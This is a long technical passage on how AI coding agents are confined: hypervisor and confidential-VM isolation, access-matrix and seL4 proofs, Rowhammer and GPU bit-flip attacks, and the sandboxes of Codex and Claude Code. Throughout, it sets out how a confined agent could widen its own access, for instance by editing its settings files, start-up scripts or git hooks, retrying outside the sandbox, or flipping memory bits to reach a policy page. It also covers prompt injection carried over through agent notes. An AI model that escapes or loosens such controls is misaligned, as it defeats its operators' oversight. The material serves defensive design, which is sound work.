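Windows runs a small second kernel beside the ordinary one, in memory that the hypervisor protects. The second kernel checks new code before the hypervisor makes it executable. A related feature, Kernel Data Protection, lets drivers mark some of their data as read-only in the second-level table, but an ordinary program such as a harness can't use it to make a policy page read-only.

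Salaün, Landlock's maintainer, also worked on the Heki proposals. The May 2024 version was much narrower than the earlier ones and locked only certain processor settings. Linux had not merged Heki by the end of that year, and it is uncertain how much has been merged since, so an operator can't count on having it.

On Apple's devices, the ordinary kernel can't write to page tables directly. Its changes have to go through the monitor, a much smaller program with higher privileges, which checks each one against its rules.

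These protections make it harder for an attacker to run new code in the kernel, but they leave most kernel data writable, because the kernel has to change data such as user IDs, seals and Landlock layers while it runs. An attacker who can write to these records can lift a process's restrictions without altering kernel code. The protections would not have stopped Copy Fail from changing file contents either, since the kernel writes to the page cache all the time. A separate kernel is therefore more useful for protecting an agent's host list.

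### Confidential computing works in the other direction

An ordinary hypervisor protects the host from the guest, but it can read and change all of the guest's memory. In confidential computing, the processor and its firmware keep the host, including its hypervisor, from reading or changing the guest's private memory. They can also produce attestation, which is signed evidence of the software the guest started with. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture provide both.

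A hospital might use a confidential virtual machine to process patient records on a cloud provider's machines without trusting the provider. This doesn't limit what an agent does inside the guest. If the harness and the agent share a confidential virtual machine, an agent that takes over its kernel can still change the policy page, and the host can't inspect the guest's memory for signs of the change.

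*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses two confidential virtual machines to protect the policy from both the agent and the host. The agent and its tools run in one. The other holds the policy, the credentials and the log, and provides the first machine's only network connection and file storage. Firmware lets the two exchange data through memory that the host can't read. The design assumes that the agent controls its own guest kernel and that the host may be helping the agent.

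Under those assumptions, the agent can send any request, but it can't alter the list, read the stored credentials or erase the log. Abdollahi and colleagues still have to trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the second machine, including a complete kernel. Attestation shows which software that machine started with, but not whether someone has taken it over since. Airlock also doesn't protect against physical attacks or rule out every hidden channel between the agent and the host.

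Airlock is a prototype for Arm, tested on a development board that approximates the intended hardware. File operations and short network messages lost less than 15 per cent of their speed, while network bandwidth fell by half or more. The researchers say that versions for AMD and Intel processors would need the two companies' cooperation.

### The policy page outside the guest

An operator doesn't need confidential computing to keep the policy page outside the agent's kernel, if they trust the host. With an ordinary microVM, the arrangement looks like this:

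1. The operator starts the guest without a network card. Its only way out is a virtual socket that leads to the proxy on the host.
2. The proxy runs under its own user ID and loads the host list from a directory that it doesn't share with the guest. It keeps the list in its own memory.
3. For each request, the proxy checks the host against the list, opens the connection itself and adds any credentials the service needs. The guest never receives them.
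4. The monitor runs with a seccomp filter and as few file permissions as possible, so an agent that breaks into it is still in a restricted process.

If the agent takes over the guest kernel, it can read and change everything in the guest and send the proxy any bytes. The policy page isn't in the guest's memory, and the second-level table has no entry that leads to it. The guest also has no device that could reach the network without the proxy, so even a compromised kernel's requests go through the check. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends a similar separation on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. Agent-written code runs in a temporary sandbox without credentials, and usually without outside network access. MicroVMs for coding agents also run on laptops, as with *SideKernel* (2026) on macOS.

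The operator still has to trust several things:

- **The processor and memory** must keep to the page tables, which a hardware fault such as Rowhammer can undermine.
- **The host's kernel and hypervisor** must have no flaw that the monitor's few system calls or the guest's own actions can reach.
- **The monitor** must handle malformed device requests safely, as Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor each failed to do in 2026.
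- **The proxy** must interpret host names correctly and must never treat the guest's input as a command. It faces the agent directly, so a simple program is better than one with many features.
- **The host's files and start-up settings** must stay out of the agent's reach. They include any script in a shared project folder that a program on the host will later run.
- **The permitted hosts** must not pass the agent's traffic on. If the list includes a site that accepts uploads, the agent can send data there without breaking any rule.

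## What can be proved, and what hardware faults undo

Even when the agent can't currently write to the policy page, the operator has to know that no sequence of permitted actions will eventually give it write access. Testing can't establish this, but a proof can if the system's rules for passing on permissions are simple enough.

### The access matrix

Security researchers call Anderson's table of subjects and objects an access matrix. It has a row for every subject and a column for every object, and each cell lists that subject's rights over that object. Subjects are also objects, because one process can have rights over another.

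Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, added rules for changing the matrix. A system has a fixed set of commands. Each command checks that certain cells contain certain rights, and then carries out a list of basic operations. The six basic operations are entering a right in a cell, deleting a right, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. For example, to let a process share a file it owns, a command checks for "own" in that process's cell for the file, and then enters "read" in another process's cell for the same file.

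A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that lacked it. Before checking whether a matrix is safe, the operator should remove trusted subjects from it. Otherwise the answer will usually be "unsafe", just because an owner can share a file. Harrison and colleagues also show how to narrow the question to one object, such as the policy page.

### Why no general method exists

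The researchers proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned over one cell, and a current state. In each step it reads the symbol under the head, replaces it, moves one cell left or right, and may change its state. No algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will ever reach a given final state.

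An access matrix can imitate any of these machines:

- Each cell of the tape is a subject. The first subject owns the second, the second owns the third, and so on, which keeps the cells in order.
- Each subject has a right over itself named after the symbol in its cell.
- The subject under the head also has a right over itself named after the machine's state.
- The last subject has a right named "end". If the head moves past it, a command creates another subject.

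Suppose the tape contains A, B and C, the head is over the second cell, and the machine is in state q. Its rule for reading B in state q is to write D, move left and enter state p. The matching command checks that subject 1 owns subject 2 and that subject 2 has the rights q and B over itself. It then makes these changes:

| Rights over itself | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Subject 1 | A | A, p |
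| Subject 2 | B, q | D |
| Subject 3 | C, end | C, end |

At most one command applies at any time, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. If the machine reaches its final state, the right named after that state appears in the matrix for the first time. An algorithm that could always detect such a leak could also determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

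There is even a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can give the right answer for every starting matrix. People can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to programming languages, whose designers can prove that their own grammar is unambiguous even though no algorithm can decide this for every grammar.

*SoK* (2025) argues that fixed access rules fail for AI agents because an agent with memory and tools can carry out any computation, so nobody can predict in general whether it will take a particular sensitive action. But an operator doesn't have to predict which permitted actions an agent will take if no combination of them can change the policy page. *AC4A* (2026), an access control framework for agents, takes this approach by treating the agent as untrusted and not letting it change its own permissions without the user's consent.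 It guarantees that the agent's actions stay within those permissions, but not that they are correct.

### Systems simple enough to check

Whether an algorithm can decide safety depends on which commands the system allows:

| Restriction on the system | Can an algorithm decide whether a right leaks? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Commands never delete or destroy anything | No |
| Each command has only one basic operation | Yes |
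| Commands never create subjects or objects | Yes, but it may take impractically long |
| Only the take-grant rules | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

The second result comes from later work by Harrison and Ruzzo, summarised in Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. In the third case, a command can't both create an object and enter rights to it, which limits how long the shortest leaking sequence can be. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrects part of the original analysis of this case, which wrongly ignored the effects of deletion. The restriction is too severe for most real systems, since even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two operations.

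The take-grant model is more useful. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented it in 1976, the same year as the undecidability result. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, describes it as a graph in which arrows represent rights. Only four rules can change the graph:

- **Take:** a program with the "take" right over something can copy any right that it has.
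- **Grant:** a program with the "grant" right over something can give it any right that the program has.
- **Create:** a program can create something new and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a program can give up its own rights.

Under these rules, a right to an existing object can only be copied from something that already holds it. The agent can therefore gain write access to the policy page only if something already has that access and a suitable chain of take and grant arrows connects that holder to the agent. To check whether this is possible, an algorithm only has to look for such a chain.

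The chain can run against the direction of an arrow. Suppose program X can take rights from program Y, and X can write to a file. Y has no rights over X, but the two can cooperate to give Y access to the file:

1. Y creates a new object and has take and grant rights over it.
2. X takes the grant right over this object from Y.
3. X grants the object its right to write to the file.
4. Y takes that right from the object.

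An operator should therefore assume that two programs under the agent's control share all their rights if either can take rights from the other or grant rights to it.

Information can also pass between programs without any change in rights. If one program can write to a file that another can read, the first can pass on secrets that the second has no right to read at their source. Bishop gives separate rules for this, so a proof that the agent can't write to the policy page does not cover what the agent can learn.

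Process restrictions such as Landlock and seccomp are simpler than the take-grant model as long as nothing outside them helps the agent. They never add rights, so a restricted process's starting rights are an upper limit. Connections to other programs can let the agent exceed that limit. Passing it an open file over a socket works like a grant, and editing a script that a more privileged program runs works like a take.

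A harness that adds temporary permissions, conditional approvals and delegation between agents moves closer to the general case, which no algorithm can decide. A sandbox should therefore have only a few fixed ways to pass on rights, so its operator can list them all and compute what they allow.

### A start-up script with too much authority

Suppose an operator's machine has three relevant objects: the agent's shell, a start-up script and the policy file. The script installs the operator's newest host list at every restart, so it needs to write to the policy file. The agent has no permission to write to that file, but the script is in a folder that the agent may edit. The access matrix is as follows, leaving out the empty column for the shell:

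| | Start-up script | Policy file |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's shell | Read, write | Read |
| Start-up script | – | Read, write |

This system has one way to pass on rights: anyone who can write to the script can use all the rights it has when it runs. The agent's authority closure is the set of rights it can eventually obtain, directly or through other programs. The operator can compute it in these steps:

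1. Start with the shell's direct rights, which are to read and write the script and to read the policy file.
2. The shell can write to the script, so add the script's rights. The right to read the policy file is already in the set, but the right to write to it is new.
3. Apply the rule again. It adds nothing, so the closure is complete.

The closure includes writing to the policy file, although the matrix didn't list that right for the shell. The method always ends because a matrix with three objects and two rights has at most 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 entries, and every round except the last adds at least one.

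The operator can now test the effect of removing each permission:

| Permission removed | Can the agent still change the policy file? | Can the script still update it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell reads the policy file | Yes | Yes |
| Shell reads the script | Yes | Yes |
| Shell writes to the script | No | Yes |
| Script writes to the policy file | No | No |

The shell should lose its permission to write to the script. It should also lose any indirect way of changing the script, such as renaming the script's folder and putting another in its place.

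The result is only as reliable as the list of rules. If an editor running outside the sandbox also loads commands from the agent's folder and the operator leaves that rule off the list, the closure will be too small.

### The seL4 integrity theorem

A closure calculation assumes that the kernel enforces the matrix correctly. Flaws such as Copy Fail show that Linux sometimes doesn't. seL4 is a microkernel, so it provides only basic services such as memory management and message passing, and leaves file systems to ordinary programs. It is small enough for researchers to prove properties of its actual code. One such proof, in *seL4* by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, covers 8,830 lines of C.

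*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proved that the seL4 kernel enforces limits on what programs can change. A program in seL4 uses an object by presenting a capability, which is a reference with rights attached that the kernel keeps in protected storage. A large system can have hundreds of thousands of capabilities, so the proof uses a simpler policy graph. The designer sorts the system's threads, memory and other objects into labelled groups and draws arrows to show what each group may do to the others. An arrow can stand for reading, writing, sending or receiving messages, resetting a message channel, granting capabilities, or "Everything", which means complete control.

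An operator could put a Linux guest with the agent's shell in one group and a small proxy with the policy page in another. The agent's group would have an arrow for sending messages to a channel, and the proxy's group would have one for receiving them. Two theorems then limit the agent:

- **Integrity:** a kernel call on the agent's behalf changes nothing outside the agent's own group except in ways that the graph permits. Here it could deliver a message to the proxy if the proxy was waiting for one.
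- **Authority confinement:** after the call, all the authority in the system is still within the limits of the graph.

The second theorem ensures that the graph is still valid when the next call begins, so both theorems apply again. The agent can't write to the policy page no matter how many calls it makes or what programs it runs, so nobody has to inspect the millions of lines of code in its Linux guest.

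The theorems apply only if the graph meets certain conditions for the agent's group:

- It must not have complete control over another group.
- It must have every right over itself.
- If one group can send capabilities to another through a message channel, each must have complete control over the other. In practice, the designer has to treat them as a single group.
- It must be allowed to send any message that a hardware interrupt can trigger, because an interrupt may arrive while the agent is running.

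The start-up script in the example fails the first condition. An agent that can rewrite the script controls it completely, so the designer would have to put the agent and the script in one group. The graph would then show that this group can write to the policy file.

The theorems don't prove that the proxy behaves properly, since it has legitimate control over the page. Sewell and colleagues discuss a similar case, a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks. A large, untrusted Linux router handles the traffic, and a small manager decides which network the router can reach. The theorems prove limits on what the router can do, but someone has to verify the manager's code separately.

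The proof took about ten person-months, and the researchers found no integrity violations in seL4. Earlier verification had already uncovered a few access control errors in its specification, which the developers had corrected.

The 2011 result covers the kernel's C code, which a compiler could still translate incorrectly. Later work proved that the kernel's binary correctly implements the C code, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. Brecknell (2022) presents the separate proofs as connected, from the binary to integrity and confidentiality, in *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*.

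To rely on these results on a real machine, an operator still has to make several assumptions:

- **Hardware:** the processor follows the definition of its instruction set, and memory keeps each bit until something is supposed to change it.
- **Boot code:** the machine loads the verified kernel and gives each program only the capabilities that the graph permits. Sewell and colleagues left a certified initial set-up for future work.
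- **Devices:** a network card or graphics processor (GPU) can often write to memory without a kernel call. Either the hardware has to limit which memory the device can reach, or the operator has to trust the device and the software that controls it.

### Rowhammer and the hardware assumption

Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows and slowly lose their charge, so the machine refreshes every row many times a second. Rowhammer is a hardware fault in which very frequent access to one row disturbs the charge in nearby rows and changes some of their bits. A program can cause this using only memory it is allowed to access.

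One changed bit can undo the separation between an agent and its policy page. Suppose the policy page is in real page 5,300, and the hypervisor's table maps one of the agent's own pages to real page 5,284. In binary, these numbers differ only in the digit worth 16. If that bit flips in the table, the agent's page maps to the policy page, even though the agent never asked the kernel or hypervisor for access.

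Kim and colleagues brought the fault to wide attention in 2014, when they caused errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from three manufacturers. They proposed that when a program accesses a row, the memory controller should sometimes, at random, refresh the neighbouring rows. Newer memory has proved more sensitive. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type.

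DDR5 memory has stronger protections, but Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) bypassed them in *Phoenix*. According to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, the attack worked on 15 devices from SK Hynix and gave the attacker full control of a system in less than two minutes. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes this as the first such takeover of a standard desktop computer with DDR5. Particle News' *Phoenix Rowhammer attack defeats DDR5 protections enabling rapid privilege escalation*, a second-hand summary, says that tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack in tests but reduced performance by about 8.4 per cent and possibly made the system less stable.

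### Bit flips on GPUs

GPUs have their own memory, which often holds the weights of an AI model. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar caused eight bit flips in the GDDR6 memory of one NVIDIA A6000 card. They then showed that a single flip could reduce the accuracy of each of five image recognition models by between 56 and 80 per cent.

The damage can be so large because, in the 16-bit format that the researchers attacked, flipping one bit can multiply a weight by 65,536, turning 0.5 into 32,768. The attacker needed to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, and error correction was off. NVIDIA recommended turning it on.

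Other research groups reported more serious attacks in spring 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that most of 25 tested GPUs with GDDR6 were vulnerable, while newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7 had resisted the attacks so far. An operator can block some of these attacks with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. But heise online's *GPUBreach* describes another attack that gives the attacker full control of the computer even with the IOMMU on.

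Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then caused far more errors on four NVIDIA cards. These are their results with error correction off:

| Card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| A4000 | 72,768 |
| A4500 | 75,024 |
| A5000 | 377,552 |
| A6000 | 114,488 |

With error correction on, the researchers still crashed the A6000 about once an hour and showed that an ordinary program could gain full control of the computer. They tested error correction only on that card, because the cloud provider of the other three didn't let them turn it on, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack works despite error correction on all four. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026.

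An operator who runs the agent's model locally should keep the model's GPU out of the agent's sandbox, or give the agent's programs a separate GPU.

### What the memory defences guarantee

The error correction on these NVIDIA cards seems to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. What it can do depends on how many of the bits are wrong:

| Wrong bits | Result |
|---|---|
| One | The hardware corrects the error |
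| Two | The hardware detects the error but can't correct it |
| Three or more | The hardware may "correct" the data to another wrong value without any warning |

This works well against rare, random errors, but an attacker can cause many errors close together. *GPUThor* reports 387 places with two wrong bits and two with three on the four cards tested. Detecting an error isn't always enough either, because programs can sometimes use the damaged data before the GPU stops. DDR5 chips also have their own error correction, but The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) quotes the Phoenix researchers as saying it does not stop Rowhammer.

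Refresh-based defences try to restore the charge before a bit flips. Since DDR4, manufacturers have built a defence called Target Row Refresh into memory chips. It looks for rows that programs access unusually often and refreshes their neighbours. The chip can't track every row, so it may miss one that is accessed often enough to flip bits in its neighbours.

Refreshing all memory three times as often stopped the Phoenix attack in tests, but another attack might still succeed. If a chip allows one row access every 45 nanoseconds, a program can make about 711,000 accesses in the 32 milliseconds between refreshes of the same row. Tripling the refresh rate reduces this to about 237,000, still far more than the 4,800 that caused errors in some LPDDR4 chips.

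*PVAC* (2026) explains that the DDR5 standard also lets the memory controller give chips extra time for protective refreshes. A newer standard feature counts the accesses to each row, which avoids missing rows. This guarantees protection only if the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows before the count reaches the smallest number that can flip a bit. That number depends on the attack pattern and the data in the cells, so manufacturers have to find the worst case. In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar knew of no commercial system that used this counting.

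### Why the theorem is still valid

The seL4 theorem guarantees that the agent can't make a forbidden change if the hardware, boot code and devices meet the theorem's assumptions and the policy graph meets its conditions. Rowhammer breaks the assumption about memory, so on a vulnerable machine the theorem no longer guarantees that the policy page stays fixed. This doesn't reveal a mistake in the proof, which assumes that memory doesn't change by itself. The same is true of the Morello proof.

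Verification is still useful on imperfect hardware because it rules out the kernel errors that attackers exploit far more often than Rowhammer. If the policy page changes despite a valid proof, the operator knows to look for the cause in the assumptions or in the trusted programs. An operator who doesn't trust the memory can put the policy page and proxy on a different machine, so that the agent's programs can't access any row of memory near the page.

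## How coding agents are confined in practice

A coding agent often runs on the computer where its user keeps passwords, login keys and other projects. Two such agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, can confine their shell commands with process restrictions and a network proxy, without needing a guest kernel or special hardware.

Harnesses vary widely in how much they confine an agent. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code. It gives the model a shell and limits only the cost and the number of steps. At the other end of the range, Codex has rules for commands, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and an operating-system sandbox on three platforms.

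### One command from the model to the kernel

Suppose a user of Claude Code on Linux has turned on its sandbox and asks the agent to install a project's packages. The model's output contains a request to run `npm ci`, which downloads the packages and may run scripts that come with them. According to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026, the command then goes through these stages:

1. The harness compares the text of the command with its permission rules. A matching "deny" rule stops the command, and some "ask" rules make the harness wait for the user's approval.
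2. The harness decides where the command will run. Users can list commands that should run outside the sandbox, but `npm ci` isn't on this user's list. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, the harness approves the command without asking, because the sandbox will contain it.
3. The harness starts the tool process through bubblewrap, a program that gives a process its own view of the files and the network without needing root. The command and everything it starts can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. The kernel refuses writes anywhere else.
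4. To download a package, npm contacts a proxy that the harness runs outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the requested host name with a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, so the user normally has to approve the package registry the first time.
5. The harness adds the output, including any errors, to the text for the model. If the sandbox made the command fail, the model may ask to run it again without the sandbox.

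The permission rules apply to the command's text, so they can't account for everything a downloaded script might do. The kernel enforces its restrictions on the running process, whatever the script does.

The list of allowed domains serves as the policy page. The proxy keeps the list in a separate process, and the command's network namespace connects to the outside only through the proxy.

Several parts of Claude Code run outside this sandbox, including hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set points) and local MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools).

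| Part | In the sandbox? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and the programs they start | Yes | The kernel and the proxy |
| Built-in tools for reading and editing files and fetching web pages | No | The harness's permission rules |
| Hooks and local MCP servers | No | Only the user's own rights |
| Commands on the user's exclusion list | No | Permission rules before they start, then only the user's own rights |
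| The harness and its proxy | No | Only the user's own rights |

In Claude Code, blocking shell commands from reading a password file doesn't block the built-in reading tool, which needs its own permission rule. The list of allowed domains doesn't limit the built-in web tool either. Anthropic notes that running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine puts the file tools, hooks and MCP servers behind the same boundary.

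### The defaults of Codex and Claude Code

The Codex entries come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Sandbox*, and the Claude Code entries come from Anthropic's documentation. WSL2 is Microsoft's system for running Linux programs on Windows.

| | Codex, June 2026 | Claude Code, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On by default | Off until the user turns it on |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
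| Linux | bubblewrap and seccomp | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter that blocks local sockets |
| Windows | Its own Windows sandbox, or the Linux one in WSL2 | The Linux sandbox in WSL2, otherwise none |
| Folders that commands can write to | The current folder and temporary folders such as /tmp | The current folder, a temporary folder for each user, and folders the user adds |
| Network for commands | Off | Through the proxy, to approved domains |
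| If the sandbox can't start on Linux | A warning at start-up | Commands run without a sandbox, unless a setting forbids it |

If its sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs without it. This "best-effort" approach suits a document viewer better than an agent. An organisation can make Claude Code exit instead by turning on the `failIfUnavailable` setting.

By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials, so the sandbox relies on its network restriction to keep those files from leaving the machine. Anthropic describes file and network isolation as depending on each other, because an agent with open network access could send out login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system to gain network access.

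Codex's default is stricter, but it interferes with ordinary work such as installing packages. Lecture slides from UT Austin, which listed the same defaults in September 2026, include a sample configuration that turns the network on, with a note that installations fail without it. According to OpenAI, turning the network on gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also enables a separate proxy feature and lists the permitted domains. A student who only wants to install a package may therefore give commands access to every host. A newer kind of configuration, described in OpenAI's *Permissions* of July 2026, puts the network switch and the domain rules in one profile, which makes the domain rules harder to forget.

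The mechanism behind the sandbox can also change. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reported that Codex on Linux used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. Codex switched to bubblewrap in version 0.115. Bubblewrap depends on user namespaces, which Ubuntu has restricted by default since version 24.04. Anthropic's solution is a rule that exempts only bubblewrap, while OpenAI's is a kernel setting that lifts the restriction for every program. The narrower exemption is safer because user namespaces expose more of the kernel.

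A host name permitted by either proxy might resolve to an address on the user's own machine, where other programs accept requests without a password. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy refuses a name that resolves only to local addresses. Codex also refuses names that resolve to private networks. OpenAI describes its check as best-effort, because a name may resolve to a different address after the check. This is another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. OpenAI says that preventing it completely would require connecting to the address that was checked, and recommends further network controls for users who expect hostile name servers.

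### Who may approve an exception

Sandboxes block some legitimate commands, so both products have a way around them. In an interactive Claude Code session, the permission mode determines who decides whether a failed command may run again outside the sandbox:

| Permission mode | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Manual, or accepting edits automatically | The user |
| Auto | A separate classifier model |
| Don't ask | Nobody, because the harness refuses |
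| Bypass permissions | Nobody, because the command runs |

A permission rule can also approve the command in advance. If the user has allowed all commands that begin with `curl`, a program for transferring data, the rule covers both the sandboxed attempt and the retry without the sandbox, though the user may have meant to allow only the first. A setting called strict sandbox mode removes the retry, but commands on the exclusion list still run outside the sandbox.

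Codex normally asks the user to approve exceptions. Users can instead choose a reviewer model, which looks for signs of data theft, credential searches, lasting damage to security and destructive actions. It refuses requests it rates as a critical risk and allows high-risk ones only with enough authorisation from the user. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run. With approvals turned off, Codex has to do what it can within the sandbox.

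A reviewer model doesn't meet Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor because nobody can analyse it completely. How much damage its mistakes can do depends on the sandbox around it. OpenAI's reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, and everything else stays within limits that the kernel enforces.

The argument for this arrangement is that people tire of approval prompts. OpenAI says the sandbox reduces "approval fatigue" because Codex doesn't have to ask about each low-risk command. Users who see fewer requests may read the remaining ones more carefully, but neither company's documentation includes measurements of this.

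### Why the agent's settings must be outside its reach

Codex can read settings from a project's `.codex` folder. If the agent's commands were allowed to write there, one of them could change the setting that keeps the network off without breaking any sandbox rule. The next time the user started Codex in that project, the harness would read the new setting and give commands network access. In terms of authority closure, an agent that can write its own settings holds every right those settings can grant.

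The protection may fail even sooner, because when someone edits Claude Code's lists of permitted folders, the harness applies the change to the next command without a restart.

Git, the program most developers use to record changes to their code, raises the same problem. Its `.git` folder can contain scripts, called hooks, that git runs at certain moments, such as before each commit. If the agent were able to write a hook, the user's next commit could run it outside the sandbox.

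In its default mode, Codex keeps the project writable but makes the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders inside it read-only, along with everything in them. If `.git` is a file that points to a folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too. OpenAI describes `.agents` and `.codex` as protected when they exist as directories, so a cautious user can create both before the first session.

The developers protected the settings in `.codex` before they added support for storing settings inside projects, and described the code change as preparation for that feature. In the accompanying test, a confined command tries to write to the settings file and to a git script, and the test passes only if both attempts fail. At first the protection worked only on macOS, but OpenAI's June 2026 documentation lists the protected folders without that limitation.

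Making all of `.git` read-only has a cost. Git has to write there to record a commit, so a commit needs an exception to the sandbox. Claude Code instead blocks writes to the scripts and configuration in `.git` and leaves the rest writable, which lets the agent commit its work. The disadvantage is that the developers have to find every dangerous file. Anthropic's list has grown long:

- Claude Code's settings files, and the folders with its skills, commands, hooks and helper agents, in the project folder and the folders above it
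- Files that a shell runs when it starts, git's own settings, and the settings folders of two popular code editors
- Files that would make git treat the project folder itself as a repository and take its configuration from there
- Most of the user's personal Claude Code folder, including stored credentials

If one of these files doesn't exist yet, Claude Code on Linux puts an empty, read-only placeholder at its path while a command runs, so that the command can't create the file. Permission to write elsewhere doesn't override these protections. Only turning off file isolation entirely removes them, and Claude Code doesn't accept that setting from a project's files. Anthropic warns that with file isolation off and automatic approval on, a command could edit the user's settings and widen its own access the next time.

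Bad settings can come from a project's publisher as well as from an agent, because a project's settings files arrive with its code. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's file could turn the unsandboxed retry back on after the user had disabled it in their personal settings. A project's file could also send the sandbox's traffic through a different proxy, where the user's list of domains didn't apply.

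In all of these cases, a file that the agent or a stranger controls determines how much freedom the agent gets. To fix this, the sandbox blocks writes to such files, and the harness ignores any setting in them that would loosen the user's restrictions. Since version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings have been unable to override a user's decision to disable the retry. An administrator can also make the sandbox mandatory, and Claude Code then ignores a project's list of commands to run outside it.

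### Instructions and notes

Coding agents also read files written for the model. Barbaste and colleagues found that harnesses automatically look for Markdown files (plain text with simple formatting) that describe a project. Such a file might contain instructions to run the tests before every commit or to leave a certain folder alone. Codex also has a memory that the agent maintains across sessions.

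An operator has to treat these files differently from settings, and from each other:

| Kind of file | Who should write it | What happens if the agent changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The user or an administrator | The harness or the kernel may permit more |
| Fixed instructions | The user or an administrator | The model may behave differently, within the same permissions |
| Notes | The agent | Nothing unusual, because this is their purpose |

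Making instructions read-only keeps their text fixed, but the model may still disregard them, just as OpenClaw-style assistants may disregard their written safety rules. An instruction that must hold in every case should be a setting that a program enforces. Harness developers seem to be moving that way. Between April and July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues saw rules for the agent's behaviour move from prompts into configuration.

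Instructions from strangers need as much care as settings from strangers. Skills are files that describe how to do a task, and they may include programs. Pirch and colleagues cite a February 2026 report in which VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw.

An agent that works on a project for weeks needs to record what it has tried and which tests are slow, so its notes can't be read-only. But writable notes can carry an attack from one session to another. If a web page with planted instructions misleads the agent on Monday, the agent may write those instructions into its notes, and on Tuesday the model will treat them as its own conclusions.

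A harness can limit the damage by passing notes to the model only as text and never taking settings or commands from them directly. The session that reads the notes should have no more rights than the session that wrote them. Keeping notes and instructions in separate files also helps, because the user can then make the instructions read-only. Claude Code's `denyWrite` setting blocks shell commands from changing chosen files, but the built-in editing tool needs a matching permission rule.

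### Confining each command with Sandlock

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and starting a container for each one can take longer than the command itself. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox for this kind of work that requires neither root privileges nor a container image.

Sandlock sets some rules before a command starts, such as which folders it may use, and the kernel enforces them through Landlock and seccomp. Other rules depend on what the program does while running, such as which host it contacts. When the program tries to connect, seccomp passes the system call to a supervising process, which checks the address and makes the connection itself so that the program can't swap the address after the check.

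Sandlock also looks up each permitted host name once, at the start of a run, and uses the resulting addresses throughout. This closes the gap that OpenAI describes in Codex's check. As a result, the user can't use a wildcard to permit a group of host names, which both Codex and Claude Code allow.

Besides blocking requests, the supervisor can redirect a command's file changes to a separate folder, where the user can review them before keeping or discarding them. It can also split a task into stages with different rights. For example, one stage may read private data but have no network connection, while another has a connection but receives only what the first stage passes to it. The user still has to divide the task sensibly, because a misled first stage can pass on harmful data.

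Sandlock refuses to run if the kernel's version of Landlock is too old. It also refuses any request that it can't check safely.

Wang and Zheng measured its cost, partly with the Redis database, on one workstation with a six-core AMD processor and 8 GB of memory.

| Test | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 260 ms |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 24 per cent fewer than with no sandbox |
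| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 24 per cent fewer than with no sandbox |
| Network round trip with a host list | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to each command. Running 50 short commands would take about 0.3 seconds with Sandlock and 13 seconds with a new Docker container each time.

The Redis test understates the overhead on an agent's network traffic, because Wang and Zheng ran it with Sandlock's default rules, which the kernel enforces by itself. When Sandlock limits an agent to a list of permitted hosts, each message goes through the supervisor, which added 35 microseconds to a round trip in a separate test. This would slow a busy database, but it makes no practical difference to an agent whose calls to a model take 0.1 to 10 seconds.

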